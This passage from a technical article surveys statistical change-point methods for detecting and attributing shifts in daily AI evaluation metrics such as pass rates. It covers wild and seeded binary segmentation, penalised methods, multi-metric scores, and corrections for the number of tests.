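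A safer approach is to set the threshold by simulation, as for a single scan, but using the same search that the analyst will run. *Nonparametric Detection of Multiple Location-Scale Change Points via Wild Binary Segmentation* (Ross, 2021) does this for a version of WBS that uses ranks instead of raw values. For each of many record lengths, Ross simulated 1,000 sequences with no change, ran the search with 10,000 random intervals, and set the threshold at the level that 5% of the sequences exceeded. After WBS splits a record, it tests each part against the threshold for that part's length. On new sequences of 100 observations with no change, the false-alarm rate was between 4.7% and 4.8%, whether the noise was bell-shaped, heavy-tailed or skewed.

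Another option avoids the threshold. As the threshold falls, WBS adds change-points one at a time, which gives a list of candidate models with 0, 1, 2 and more changes. The strengthened Schwarz information criterion scores the model with k changes as

(T/2) × log(σ̂ₖ²) + k × (log T)^α

where σ̂ₖ² is the average squared error left after fitting the k changes, and the analyst picks the model with the lowest score. The first term rewards a close fit, and the second charges a fixed price per change. The ordinary Schwarz criterion has α = 1; Fryzlewicz uses 1.01, which satisfies the theory's requirement of a slightly stronger penalty while hardly altering the result.

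For 180 days of data, the criterion adds a penalty of about 5.3 for each change. Including a first change is justified if it reduces the squared error by at least about 5.7%, which happens when its CUSUM statistic is at least about 3.2 standard deviations. The criterion is therefore about as strict as the default threshold, with a similar risk of false alarms. However, it does not require a separate estimate of σ, which rounding makes unreliable for a pass rate out of 50 tasks. The analyst must still set a maximum number of changes. With nearly as many changes as days, the leftover error approaches zero and its logarithm falls without limit, so the lowest score would go to a model with far too many changes.

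### A four-day drop

Suppose the running pass rate falls by 3 points after day 88 and recovers after day 92. This drop is about as small and short as the one caused by the harmful prompt line in Claude Code.

The best interval for detecting the drop contains the four bad days and all 88 normal days on one side of it. Its weight is √(88 × 4 / 92), or 1.96. Adding more normal days could never raise the weight above √4, or 2, because the average of the four bad days would still be noisy. For the expected statistic to reach 3.22σ, the drop must be about 1.65 daily standard deviations, which is 11.5 points with 50 tasks a day. The 3-point drop would produce an expected statistic of 0.8σ, so WBS would almost certainly miss it.

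For 3 points to equal 1.65 standard deviations, the daily noise must fall to 1.8 points, which takes about 735 tasks a day, roughly 15 times as many as in the running example. That many tasks would give about an even chance of detection. An 80% chance would take about 1,170 tasks a day. With the stricter constant of 1.3, an even chance would take about 1,240.

With 735 tasks a day, the drop would contribute only about 0.5σ to the CUSUM statistic for the whole record. Ordinary binary segmentation would almost certainly miss it, so local intervals are needed to find it. If WBS finds one end of the drop, it will usually find the other too, because both tests depend mainly on the same four days.

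A better algorithm could reduce the number of tasks needed, but only partly. Cho and Kirch cite a limit on detecting temporary shifts like this one. As records grow, no test can reliably distinguish a shift lasting δ days out of T from noise if its size in standard deviations, times √δ, is clearly below √(2 log(T/δ)). For four days out of 180, the limit is roughly 1.4 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 515 tasks a day.

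For gaps of four days, Fryzlewicz's formula gives about 164,000 random intervals, but a 180-day record has only 180 × 179 / 2 = 16,110 different intervals. The formula's number is sufficient but often much larger than necessary. Among 5,000 random intervals, about 21 would end on the last bad day and include at least 20 normal days before the drop, and any of these would have at least 93% of the greatest possible weight. Still, 5,000 draws would cover only about 27% of the possible intervals, and if a record had several short changes close together, the draws might not include a good interval.

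With a record this short, the operator should search every interval. That takes 971,970 comparisons of two averages, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second, and everyone who repeats the analysis gets the same answer. But the number of comparisons grows with the cube of the record length. An hourly record of the same 180 days would need about 13 billion, and the simulations for the threshold would multiply that by a thousand. A full search would be impractical for a record with one value per minute.

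### Choosing intervals more carefully

Seeded binary segmentation replaces the random intervals with a fixed set. The first layer is the whole record, and each later layer contains shorter, evenly spaced, overlapping intervals. In the simplest version, the interval length halves with each layer, so an interval produces a left half, a right half and a middle piece that overlaps both. Kovács and colleagues recommend a finer version in which the length shrinks by a factor of √2 with each layer.

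For 180 days, the finer version gives about 860 intervals, including some duplicates among the shortest. Nearly nine in ten last about ten days or less. Only about one in ten random intervals is that short, and the average one covers about a third of the record. Long intervals take most of the computing time and are the least useful when changes are frequent.

Kovács and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated signals from the 2014 article. For a signal with 497 observations and six changes, the seeded intervals had a total length of 19,100 observations, compared with 833,800 for 5,000 random ones. The seeded method was a little less accurate. The largest distance from a true change to the nearest estimate, or from an estimate to the nearest true change, averaged 15.8 observations instead of 9.1. On another signal, the seeded method was also less accurate until the researchers used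 a denser set of intervals, which still had only a tenth of the total length of the random ones. Reducing the total length matters most when each comparison takes a lot of computation. In a test with 20 related series, where every split required fitting a model of how the series depended on one another, seeded intervals took about 28 seconds to reach an accuracy for which WBS needed about 2,300.

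Seeded intervals are better for hourly records or anything longer. They work less well for the four-day drop, because a fixed set may not contain an interval that starts weeks earlier and ends on the last bad day. An interval with four normal days and four bad ones has a weight of only 1.4, so the drop would have to be about 2.3 standard deviations to be detected, instead of 1.65.

*Detecting possibly frequent change-points* (Fryzlewicz, 2020) shows that WBS also performs much worse when a record contains many changes. WBS draws all its intervals at the start, so after a few cuts the remaining parts may contain hardly any of them. The paper proposes WBS2, which draws a small number of intervals (100 in the paper's experiments), makes the best cut, and then draws the same number of new intervals inside each part. It repeats this without a threshold until it has ranked every possible change-point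 by strength.

To decide how many of these changes to keep, WBS2 looks for a steep drop in the list of CUSUM values. If the largest values, in units of σ, were 9.1, 7.8, 7.0, 2.9, 2.7 and 2.6, the steepest relative drop would be from 7.0 to 2.9, so the method would report three changes. WBS2 uses the threshold only to check that the value after the drop is small enough to be noise, so a rough estimate of σ is enough. This is useful because frequent changes make σ hard to estimate. WBS2 probably helps less when a record contains one weak change, because there is then no steep drop to find. In the running example, the real change has an expected value of 3.8σ, and noise alone can come close to 3σ.

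Narrowest-over-threshold selects the shortest interval whose statistic exceeds the threshold, instead of the interval with the largest statistic. *Narrowest-Over-Threshold Detection of Multiple Change-points and Change-point-like Features* (2016) explains why this should isolate a single change. If the threshold is high enough to exclude noise, the chosen interval must contain at least one change. If the collection also includes a qualifying interval shorter than the gap between changes, the chosen interval is at least as short, so it cannot contain two changes.

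Kovács and colleagues prove that narrowest-over-threshold selection with seeded intervals achieves the best possible rates, up to constants, without requiring the analyst to know the shortest gap between changes. This fixes the theoretical weakness of WBS. However, a slightly different threshold can produce a different set of dates under the narrowest rule, whereas lowering the threshold in WBS only adds change-points to those already found. They also found that the original WBS rule, which takes the largest statistic, works better when there is more noise, which favours it for daily pass rates.

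The narrowest rule has a clearer advantage when a metric bends instead of jumping, for example when quality begins a slow decline. In *LABS*, Fryzlewicz gives the example of a line that rises for 200 observations, stays flat for 200 and falls for 200. The best-fitting single bend is near observation 300, in the middle of the flat stretch, although the real bends are at 200 and 400. This happens even without noise, so more data would not help. According to the article, WBS and seeded binary segmentation apply to jumps in the mean and do not extend to this case, but narrowest-over-threshold does, because a short enough interval contains only one bend.

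Look-Ahead Binary Segmentation (LABS) solves the same problem by rechecking the bends it has already accepted. It first accepts the bend at 300 and searches both halves, where it finds the true bends at 200 and 400. It then tests for a bend again using only the data between 200 and 400, finds none, and discards the one at 300.

### Penalised methods

An analyst can also choose all the change-points at once instead of cutting the record step by step. Penalised least squares selects the set of changes that minimises the total squared error plus a fixed penalty λ for each change. PELT (pruned exact linear time) finds the exact minimum and saves time by discarding dates that cannot be the last change in the best solution. Changes that cancel each other are less of a problem for this approach. In the 300-observation example, the three changes together reduce the squared error by 40σ² on average.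 With λ = 2σ² log T, their combined penalty is 34σ², so they would tend to be included, although the best single change would reduce the error by only about 5σ². A short drop is harder to detect because its beginning and end each add a penalty. At this value of λ, the four-day drop would have to be about 2.3 standard deviations to be worth including.

Wang and colleagues prove that penalised least squares achieves the same near-optimal rates as their restricted WBS with less computation and only one setting, which needs to be chosen as carefully as a threshold. Ross tested a version of PELT that does not assume bell-curve noise. With the default penalty, it detected at least one change in about 40% of 100-observation sequences that had none. Ross then chose the penalty by simulation to reduce false alarms to about 5%. On 1,000 observations with bell-curve noise and a rise of two standard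 deviations lasting 20 observations, the recalibrated PELT's count of changes was off by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.13 for Ross's rank-based WBS and 1.08 for PELT with the default penalty. The rank-based WBS was better at finding changes in spread. For a pass rate recorded once a day, calibrating the false-alarm rate on simulated unchanged records probably matters more than the choice between PELT and a full search of all intervals.

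## How can dozens of metrics be combined into one test?

An operator with 40 metrics could run the CUSUM test on each one separately, but there would be 40 times as many chances for noise to produce a large value. To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole set near the 4% of a single scan, the operator must raise the threshold from √(2 log 180), or 3.2σ, to √(2 log(40 × 180)), or 4.2σ. At the higher threshold, the operator needs about 87 tasks a day instead of 56 for an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point drop in the pass rate.

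Looking at the metrics together can make up for this, because a change in the model often moves several of them on the same day. At each possible split τ, most methods compute the CUSUM value C_j(τ) of every metric j and combine the 40 values into one score. They then take the split with the highest score. The methods differ mainly in how they combine the values.

The calculations below assume that the operator has divided each metric by its noise standard deviation, so that σ = 1, and that the noise is normally distributed and independent between days and between metrics. If the metrics are correlated, some of these thresholds can be far too low.

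### The largest value or the sum of squares

The simplest scores are the maximum and the sum of squares:

M(τ) = largest of |C_1(τ)|, …, |C_40(τ)|

Q(τ) = C_1(τ)² + … + C_40(τ)²

The maximum works best when one metric changes a lot, and the sum of squares works best when many metrics change a little. Cho and Kirch explain that the sum's signal grows in proportion to the number of metrics that change, while its noise grows only with the square root of the number monitored.

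In the running example, the three changed metrics each have an expected CUSUM value of 3.8, below the threshold of 4.2, so the maximum test seems likely to fail. The sum of squares looks better. With no change, each squared value averages 1, so the sum over all 40 metrics averages 40. Each changed metric adds the square of its expected value, about 14.6, which raises the expected sum to 84. A standard bound gives a threshold of 40 + 2√(40 log 180) + 2 log 180, or about 79, which is below the expected sum.

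However, these expected values exaggerate the difference. The maximum test detects the change if any of the three metrics exceeds 4.2. Each does so about 35% of the time, so at least one does about 72% of the time. The sum of squares exceeds 79 only about 60% of the time, but that threshold is stricter than necessary, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Lowering it to about 73 gives the same 4% false-alarm rate as the maximum test and raises the chance of detection to 74%, so the two tests are about equally good here.

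They differ clearly on other patterns. The table gives the approximate chance of detecting a change after day 90, counting only the split at the true date.

| What changes | Maximum (threshold 4.2) | Sum of squares (threshold 73) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metric, by 0.8 standard deviations | 88% | 35% |
| 3 metrics, by 0.57 | 72% | 74% |
| 20 metrics, by 0.3 | 24% | over 99% |

An operator who doesn't know which pattern to expect can run both tests. With stricter thresholds of about 4.4 for the maximum and 76 for the sum, the two together raise false alarms in about 4% of unchanged records. The chance that one or both detect the change is then at least 84% for the first row, 67% for the second and 99% for the third. Running both seems a sensible default for 40 metrics.

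### Adding only the large values

Most of the noise in the sum of squares comes from metrics that did not change. Enikeeva and Harchaoui (2013), in *High-Dimensional Change-Point Detection with Sparse Alternatives*, reduce this noise with a scan statistic, which adds only the m largest squares. If the operator knew that exactly three metrics had changed, adding the three largest squares would detect the change nearly 80% of the time, a little more often than either test above. Sorting the squares gives the best group of three without trying all 9,880 possible groups.

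In practice, the operator doesn't know how many metrics changed (m) and has to try every value from 1 to 40, each with its own threshold. The formula in Enikeeva and Harchaoui's proofs gives a threshold of about 140 for m = 3, but the expected sum for the three changed metrics is only 47. Such formulas guarantee few false alarms, but their thresholds can be too high to detect changes in a record of this size, so a simulated threshold is better.

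Another way to leave out the unchanged metrics is to set a cut-off π for each value. This is the approach of Cho and Fryzlewicz (2016), in *Multiple change-point detection for high-dimensional time series via Sparsified Binary Segmentation*. Their score is

S(τ) = sum of those |C_j(τ)| that exceed π

They set π high enough that noise alone should almost never exceed it, and treat any score above zero as evidence of a change. The score is above zero exactly when the largest value exceeds π, so this test detects no more changes than the maximum does with the same cut-off. But it dates them better, because the thresholded sum is usually highest where several metrics agree, while the maximum takes its date from one metric, whose noise may have moved the peak by several days.

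Cho and Fryzlewicz constructed two examples in which a score simpler than the thresholded sum fails. In both, the change is in how strongly a series fluctuates, and the data are first transformed so that it appears as a change in the mean. In the first example, one series out of 100 changed halfway through 1,024 observations. Noise from the other 99 moved the peak of the average CUSUM value far from the true date, while the maximum and the thresholded sum still gave the right date. In the second, 50 of the 100 series changed after observation 100 and then became so autocorrelated that they produced large CUSUM values in the wrong places. One such value was enough to make the maximum peak at the wrong date, but the average and the thresholded sum gave the right one. The examples show that these failures can happen, but not how often they do.

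The cut-off is hard to choose. Cho (2016), in *Change-point detection in panel data via double CUSUM statistic*, points out that more autocorrelated series need higher cut-offs, so an operator might have to choose 40 of them. The double CUSUM instead lets the data decide how many metrics to include. At each split, it sorts the absolute CUSUM values from largest to smallest and then looks for a step in the sorted list, much as the ordinary CUSUM statistic looks for a step in time. With p metrics, the score for the m largest values is

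D_m = √( m(2p − m) / 2p ) × ( average of the m largest − sum of the others / (2p − m) )

The operator takes the m with the highest score. The formula uses 2p instead of p, as if there were another p metrics with values of zero. With p, the square root would shrink as m approached p, which would lower the score for a change that affected every metric.

Suppose five metrics have the values 3.9, 3.8, 3.7, 0.9 and 0.7 at some split.

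| Metrics included (m) | Average of the m largest | Sum of the others / (10 − m) | Score D_m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 3.85 | 0.66 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3.80 | 0.23 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 3.08 | 0.12 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 2.60 | 0 | 4.1 |

The score is highest for the three large values. The step is less clear with 40 metrics, because the largest of 37 noise values is typically around 2.4. The best m may then include several unchanged metrics. Cho does not claim that the method reliably identifies the metrics that changed.

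The exponent on the first factor in D_m, here 1/2, determines which changes the score detects best. Removing the factor makes the score behave much like the maximum. Cho also tested the sum of the score with the factor and log p times the score without it. In simulations with 250 series, 100 observations and fairly weak correlation between series, this sum had high power whether the change affected a few series or many. The score without the factor did better than the square-root version except when a very large share of the series changed.

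### Weighting the metrics

The operator can also combine the metrics before computing any score, by taking a weighted average each day and running an ordinary CUSUM test on it. The ideal weights are proportional to the change in each metric, so metrics that fall get negative weights. A rise in refusals and a fall in the pass rate then add up instead of cancelling out. In the running example, the ideal weights are equal for the three changed metrics and zero for the other 37. The expected statistic is √3 × 3.8σ, or 6.6σ, compared with 1.8σ for a plain average of all 40.

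The operator doesn't know these weights, but Wang and Samworth (2016), in *High-dimensional changepoint estimation via sparse projection*, describe how to estimate them.

1. Make a table of CUSUM values with one row for each metric and one column for each split.
2. Move every value towards zero by a fixed amount λ, and set values smaller than λ to zero.
3. Find the single column of weights and the single curve over time whose product comes closest to the remaining table. (In linear algebra, the weights are the table's leading left singular vector.)
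4. Apply the weights to the original metrics and run CUSUM on the result.

This works because a single change produces a curve of the same shape in every affected row, with its peak at the date of the change. The curves differ only in height and sign, and their signed heights are proportional to the ideal weights.

Shrinking the values in step 2 removes much of the noise. Wang and Samworth tested this on 1,000 series of 500 observations, with a change in 30 of the series. When the changed series had expected CUSUM values of about 4σ, as in the running example, the estimated weights captured about 83% of the signal that ideal weights would have captured with shrinking, but only about 54% without it. For 40 metrics and 180 days, the λ they recommend in practice is 1.6, while the value from their theory is 4.6. The theoretical value would remove most of the running example's signal because it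 is above the 3.8 expected for each changed metric.

This method works best when a moderate number of unknown metrics each change slightly. If only one metric changes, the ideal weighted average is that metric alone, so taking the maximum across metrics is enough. The estimated weights also fit some of the noise, so the final CUSUM test needs a higher threshold than the usual 3.2σ. Wang and Samworth avoid this problem in their proofs by estimating the weights from every other observation and the date of the change from the rest, but they recommend using all the data in practice.

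### Counting small p-values

Higher criticism asks whether there are more surprising metrics than chance would produce. It starts from a p-value for each metric, the probability that an unchanged metric would give a test result at least as extreme. This makes it easy to combine a pass rate, a latency and a count of rare failures, because each can have its own test. Gong, Kipnis and Xie (2024), in *Higher-Criticism for Sparse Multi-Stream Change-Point Detection*, sort the p-values of N data streams from smallest to largest and compute

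HC = largest value of √N × ( n/N − π_(n) ) / √( (n/N)(1 − n/N) )

where π_(n) is the nth smallest p-value and n runs up to a fifth of N. If no stream has changed, about a share n/N of the p-values should be below n/N, so π_(n) should be close to n/N. A much smaller π_(n) means that there are too many small p-values.

This version is a poor choice for three changes among 40 metrics. Even if the three p-values were almost zero, the value at n = 3 would be only 1.8, which noise could easily produce somewhere in a search over 179 splits. Another common version divides by √(π_(n)(1 − π_(n))) and has no such ceiling. Gong and colleagues probably used this second version in at least some of their experiments, since their alarm limit for 100 streams was 9.93 and the formula above could never exceed 5 for 100 streams.

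Gong and colleagues study live detection. Their method runs a separate Page's CUSUM on each stream and combines the streams' p-values at every time step. In a single simulated run with 500 streams, four rose by 0.35 standard deviations at time 2,000, and the score then exceeded an alarm limit of 5. The comparisons with other methods used 100 or 10,000 independent streams, with 500 repetitions of each setting. They set every method's limit to give one false alarm per 5,000 observations on average. Each affected stream in the table appears to have shifted by about one standard deviation, judging by how the delays vary with the size of the change.

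| Streams affected, out of 100 | Higher criticism | Smallest p-value | Likelihood mixture | Sum of log p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.3 | 18.2 | 30.1 | 613.0 |
| 3 | 10.3 | 12.2 | 13.2 | 33.1 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The numbers are average detection delays, measured in observations. The smallest p-value corresponds to the maximum test, and the sum of log p-values treats all streams alike, as the sum of squares does. The likelihood mixture assumes that about a tenth of the streams change. Higher criticism was fastest when up to five streams changed, but with three it was only about two observations faster than the smallest p-value. When ten of 10,000 streams changed, the two had nearly equal delays of 12.4 and 12.7. For an operator with 40 metrics, the difference may be too small to justify using a less familiar score.

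### When sparsity matters

Liu, Gao and Samworth (2019), in *Minimax rates in sparse, high-dimensional changepoint detection*, calculated how large a change must be for any test to detect it reliably. They measure its total squared size, which is the sum of the squared expected CUSUM values at the true split, or about 44 in the running example. For p metrics, T days and a change in at most s metrics, the necessary size is, up to a constant factor,

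√( p log log 8T ) if s is at least √( p log log 8T )

s × log( e p log log 8T / s² ) if s is smaller, or log log 8T if that is larger

Here e is 2.718. The first line applies to dense changes, for which adding all the squares works best. The second applies to sparse changes, where a test should ignore small values. No test can do much better than these limits, and Liu and colleagues constructed one that reaches them without knowing s. It tries several cut-offs and adds the squares of the values above each, after subtracting the average that noise would contribute. For 40 metrics and 180 days, the cut-off is 3.6 if the operator expects three metrics to change and 2.2 if the operator expects eight. For nine or more, the cut-off is zero and the score becomes the sum of squares.

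The boundary is at about 9 metrics out of 40 (22%) and about 141 out of 10,000 (1.4%). For 40 metrics, the formula gives a limit between about 5 and 11, however many metrics change. For 10,000, it gives 11 for a change in one metric and about 141 for a dense change.

A direct calculation gives similar results. The sum of squares needs nearly twice as many tasks a day as the maximum to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in one of 40 metrics, and about 15 times as many for a change in one of 10,000. With only 40 metrics, however, using the maximum can be the worse mistake, because if all 40 change by the same amount, it needs about five times as many tasks as the sum. An operator with dozens of metrics therefore has little need for the most refined sparse methods, but shouldn't rely on the maximum alone.

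The formula leaves out constant factors. Liu and colleagues found these exactly for dense changes and to within a factor of √2 for sparse ones, but their results hold only as the problem size grows without limit. An operator with 40 metrics therefore cannot use the formula to decide whether a particular change is detectable. The formula also covers only whether a change happened, not when. Liu and colleagues' test compares the first day of the record with the last, the first two days with the last two, the first four with the last four, and so on, which can be enough to detect a change but not to date it.

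### Several changes, each with its own metrics

Cho and Kirch argue that combining metrics and finding several changes are separate problems. Wild binary segmentation solves the problem of finding several changes, and any of the scores above can replace its single-metric CUSUM statistic. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, except that a cut now applies to all 40 metrics, even if only three of them changed.

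Wang and Samworth do this with their weighted average, estimating new weights in every interval. They note that different changes may affect different metrics, so weights estimated from the whole record can be a mixture that suits none of the changes. Changes can therefore interfere with each other through the weights, as well as by cancelling out over time, which WBS was designed to avoid.

For example, suppose three metrics drop by 0.57 standard deviations after day 60, and another three drop by the same amount after day 120. At day 60, a scan of the whole record gives expected values of 3.6σ for the first group and 1.8σ for the second, even though the second group has not changed yet. A scan of days 1 to 120 gives 3.1σ and zero, so the shorter interval weakens the signal but separates the groups. Once the search has found both dates, the operator should therefore recompute the CUSUM values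 for each change using only the days between the neighbouring changes, and start from those values when identifying which metrics moved.

Wang and Samworth illustrate their method with 1,000 simulated series of 2,000 observations each. The data contain three changes, each affecting 40 series, and neighbouring changes share half of those series. The changes are about 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 standard deviations per series. Even in an interval containing no other change, the largest would have an expected CUSUM value of about 3.2σ in any one affected series, below the threshold of about 5.4σ that the maximum test would need. The combined method found all three changes close to their true dates.

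Cho's simulations show how the choice of score affects such a search, although they use ordinary binary segmentation. They had 250 series of 250 observations each, with three changes that affected 75%, 25% and 10% of the series. All three changes had about the same total squared size, so the one that affected 75% of the series was the smallest in each series. The combined double CUSUM found and correctly dated all three in over 80% of the simulated records. The thresholded sum and the double CUSUM without its first factor tended to miss the most widespread change because of its small size in each series.

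Allowing for several changes also makes each one harder to detect. Pilliat, Carpentier and Verzelen (2020), in *Optimal multiple change-point detection for high-dimensional data*, derived the limit for this case. Their formula replaces log log 8T with log(T/r), where r is the number of days to the nearest other change or the end of the record. For a 180-day record, this term is 0.7 for a change in the middle and 3.8 for one that lasts four days. Their method reaches the limit, up to a constant factor, and does not require r or the number of affected metrics to be known. It tests a fixed grid of intervals and gives priority to the shortest ones that show a change, much as narrowest-over-threshold selection does for a single metric.

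With 40 metrics and 180 days of data, the operator can still search every interval. This takes about 39 million comparisons of two averages, 40 times as many as for one metric, which an ordinary computer can handle.

### Setting the threshold

A search over many intervals needs a higher threshold than a single scan. With the maximum score and a threshold of 4.2, comparisons between neighbouring days alone would cause a false alarm in about one in six unchanged records. Threshold formulas for the other scores are often too strict or unavailable. *Package ‘InspectChangepoint’* (Wang, Follain and Samworth, 2022) documents a function in Wang and Samworth's software that computes the threshold, but an operator can set one for any score by simulation, as with a single metric, using simulated records that each consist of 40 independent series of 180 days.

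If the operator uses 1,000 simulated records to aim for a 5% false-alarm rate, the true rate will usually be between about 3.6% and 6.4%. To combine the maximum and the sum of squares, the operator computes both on each simulated record and raises both thresholds until only 5% of the records exceed either threshold.

Simulation requires a model of the noise, and a bell curve fits latency or rare failures poorly. Permutation uses the real data instead. The operator shuffles the 180 days at random, reruns the search, and repeats this 1,000 times. If nothing changed and the days are independent, every order is equally likely, so the real record's score should be in the top 5% of scores only about 5% of the time.

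The operator must shuffle whole days, keeping each day's 40 values together. Shuffling each metric separately would destroy any tendency of the metrics to fluctuate together, and the threshold could then be too low. If the record contains a change, shuffling mixes the days before and after it, which adds a little noise. In the running example, this would raise the variance of the three changed metrics by about 8% and make the threshold slightly too high. Shuffling causes a more serious problem when successive days resemble each other, because it removes that resemblance.

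## Which metrics moved, and how certain can the answer be?

A joint test can show that some of the 40 metrics probably changed around a certain date, but an engineer also needs to know which ones. The usual significance levels are wrong for comparing each metric's average before and after that date, because the search selected the date for having different data on either side. Even an unchanged metric adds noise to the search, which is more likely to select a date where that noise happens to look like a step.

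The problem is largest when one metric alone determines the date. Noise raises an unchanged metric's CUSUM statistic above 3.2 in about one record in 800 at a date fixed in advance, but in about one in 25 at whichever of the 179 possible dates gives the largest statistic. An operator who picks that date from the data and then treats it as fixed in advance would therefore understate the false-alarm rate by a factor of about 30.

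When several metrics determine the date together, each has less influence on it. Ouerfelli, Arlot and colleagues (2026), in *Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection*, measured how the remaining influence affects false detections. They simulated five series of 500 observations, shifted three of them halfway through, and estimated the date of the change from all five. They then tested the two unchanged series as one block, with a nominal error rate of 5%. At the estimated date, the test wrongly reported a change in 7% of records when the shift was 0.4 standard deviations, in 10% when it was 0.3, and in 25% when it was 0.15. At the true date, the same test was wrong 5% to 6% of the time. The effect is worse for weak changes, probably because noise then has more influence on the estimated date.

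Testing many metrics causes a second problem, since each test is another chance to be wrong. The family-wise error rate is the probability of naming at least one metric that did not change. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARM*, measured this rate in 600 simulated 120-day records for each setting. In each record, two of the series changed after day 60. The noise produced extreme values more often than a bell curve would. The naive method tested each series at the detected date with a nominal error rate of 10%.

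| Number of series | Naive tests: at least one false name | Expected from the number of tests alone | ARM: at least one false name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 27% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 67% | 57% | 8.2% |
| 20 | 89% | 85% | 8.5% |
| 40 | 99% | 98% | 10.8% |

Most of the naive method's errors must come from the number of tests, although Peng and colleagues attribute them to the choice of date. The naive tests apparently included no correction for the number of series, and the third column shows how often independent 10% tests would go wrong even at a date fixed in advance. The figures in the table are also for a detector that had the date exactly right, and errors were about as common when the date was wrong by 20 days. This simulation is good evidence against uncorrected testing, but the one by Ouerfelli and colleagues is more informative about the effect of choosing the date.

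### Attribution by rank maxima

Peng and colleagues' method, attribution by rank maxima (ARM), corrects for both problems. The operator takes a window of n days around the alarm and proceeds as follows.

1. Within each series, replace every value with its rank, from 1 for the lowest day to n for the highest.
2. At each possible split, compute one score for a change in level and one for a change in spread.
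3. Keep the largest score over all splits and both kinds of change.
4. Shuffle the days, keeping each day's values together, and repeat the first three steps. Note the largest score of any series. Do this several hundred times.
5. Name every series whose real score is higher than the noted score in at least 90% of the shuffles, for a family-wise error rate of 10%.

The level score for a split after day t is

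| sum of (rank − (n + 1)/2) over days 1 to t | / √( t(n − t)(n + 1) / 12 )

The denominator is the standard deviation that the sum would have if every order of the days were equally likely. The spread score squares each rank's distance from the middle rank, so unusually high and unusually low days both produce large values.

The six pass rates from the earlier CUSUM example (60, 58, 62, 52, 54 and 50) have ranks 5, 4, 6, 2, 3 and 1. The first three ranks add up to 15, which is 4.5 more than three times the middle rank of 3.5. Dividing this difference by 2.29 gives a level score of 1.96, the highest of any split. If the 62 had been 95, its rank would still be 6 and the score would not change, so ranks suit metrics such as latency, where a few days can be extreme. But six days are far too few for this test, because the three highest or three lowest values come first in a tenth of all possible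 orders.

Taking the maximum over all dates in step 3 accounts for the choice of date. The calculation does not use the date the detector picks, but a series' score on that date cannot exceed its maximum, which the threshold already allows for. Step 4 accounts for the number of metrics by comparing each series with the largest score that any series reaches by chance. This is the Westfall–Young method, and shuffling whole days preserves the correlations between metrics.

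The Westfall–Young method requires the unchanged metrics to keep the same relationship with one another throughout the window. A new release might break this condition by making latency and response length rise and fall together more closely, even though neither metric changes on its own. As a fallback, Peng and colleagues offer Holm's method, which has no such requirement. It uses a separate p-value for each metric, calculated by comparing the metric's score with the scores of shuffled ranks. With 40 metrics and an error rate of 10%, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.10/40, the next at most 0.10/39, and so on. The operator stops at the first metric that misses its threshold.

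In simulations with ten series, three of which changed, both methods kept the family-wise error rate between 3% and 11% across four noise distributions, three kinds of correlation between series and three ways of choosing the date. Peng and colleagues also tested how well ARM finds the right metrics, using 20 series, three of which changed. Their measure, the F1 score, is 1 when the list is exactly right and falls when it omits changed series or includes unchanged ones. The average F1 score was 0.985 to 0.987 for a shift of 1.8, depending on the noise, and 0.88 to 0.99 for a shift of 1.1.

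These scores are encouraging, but both shifts were large. If their sizes are in standard deviations, the "weak" shift of 1.1 has an expected CUSUM statistic of 6.0 in a 120-day window, compared with 3.8 for each changed metric in the running example. ARM would do much worse on that example.

ARM also tests for a change anywhere in the window, not just at the date of the alarm. If a metric had shifted on day 40 for an unrelated reason, ARM could name it after an alarm about day 90, so the operator should check which split gave each named metric its highest score. ARM labels the change in each named metric as one of level or spread. In a test on 300 simulated records, only two of 2,260 labels were wrong, but the method doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

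ARM's main assumption is that the days are independent, as it is whenever an operator sets a threshold by shuffling days. Peng and colleagues applied ARM to five daily financial series around the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008, along with three artificial control series. ARM flagged a change in spread in all five financial series and in none of the controls. But only the controls, which were independent random draws, satisfy the assumption, because markets have long calm and turbulent spells. The example therefore gives little information about how often ARM would wrongly flag a real series.

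Bücher and Decker (2026), in *Simultaneous Change-Point Inference for High-Dimensional Functional Time Series*, allow dependence between days as well as between metrics. Their method computes the older, unweighted CUSUM statistic for each metric and estimates a separate change date for each. It then subtracts the averages before and after that date, leaving out the days close to it, so that mostly noise remains. It cuts the record into blocks of consecutive days and multiplies the noise in each block by a random number, using the same number for every metric. This preserves the runs of similar days within each block and the correlations between metrics. Repeating this step with new random numbers shows how large the highest statistic can get by chance, which gives one threshold for all the metrics.

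The operator names the metrics above that threshold, removes them, and recalculates the threshold for the rest until no remaining metric exceeds it. The error guarantee is approximate and depends on having many blocks, each long enough to span the dependence. A 180-day record might contain only a dozen two-week blocks. The operator would need to put the metrics on a common scale first, because otherwise the noisiest would determine the threshold.

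### Accepting some false names

An operator might accept an occasional mistake in the list of changed metrics if most of it is right. The false discovery rate is the expected share of listed metrics that did not change, with the share counted as zero if the list is empty. Peng and colleagues offer two ways to control this rate, and both work however the metrics are correlated.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure sorts the p-values of the d metrics from smallest to largest. It finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most

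kα / ( d × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d) )

where α is the permitted false discovery rate, and it names the first k metrics. With 40 metrics and a rate of 10%, naming three metrics requires all three p-values to be at most 0.0018. Holm's method requires only about 0.0025 and gives a stronger guarantee. Benjamini–Yekutieli becomes more lenient than Holm only when at least five metrics stand out, so it has little to offer for a change as sparse as the one in the running example. It also needs more than 1,700 shuffles before it can name a single metric, because fewer shuffles cannot produce a small enough p-value.

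The other procedure, e-BH, uses e-values, which measure the evidence that a metric changed. An e-value is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the metric did not change, so large values are rare without a change. ARM gives a metric an e-value of 1/s if its p-value is at most s, a limit fixed in advance, and zero otherwise. The procedure then names every metric with a p-value of at most s, provided that there are at least ds/α of them. For d = 40 metrics, a rate of α = 10% and s = 0.0075, at least three metrics must qualify.

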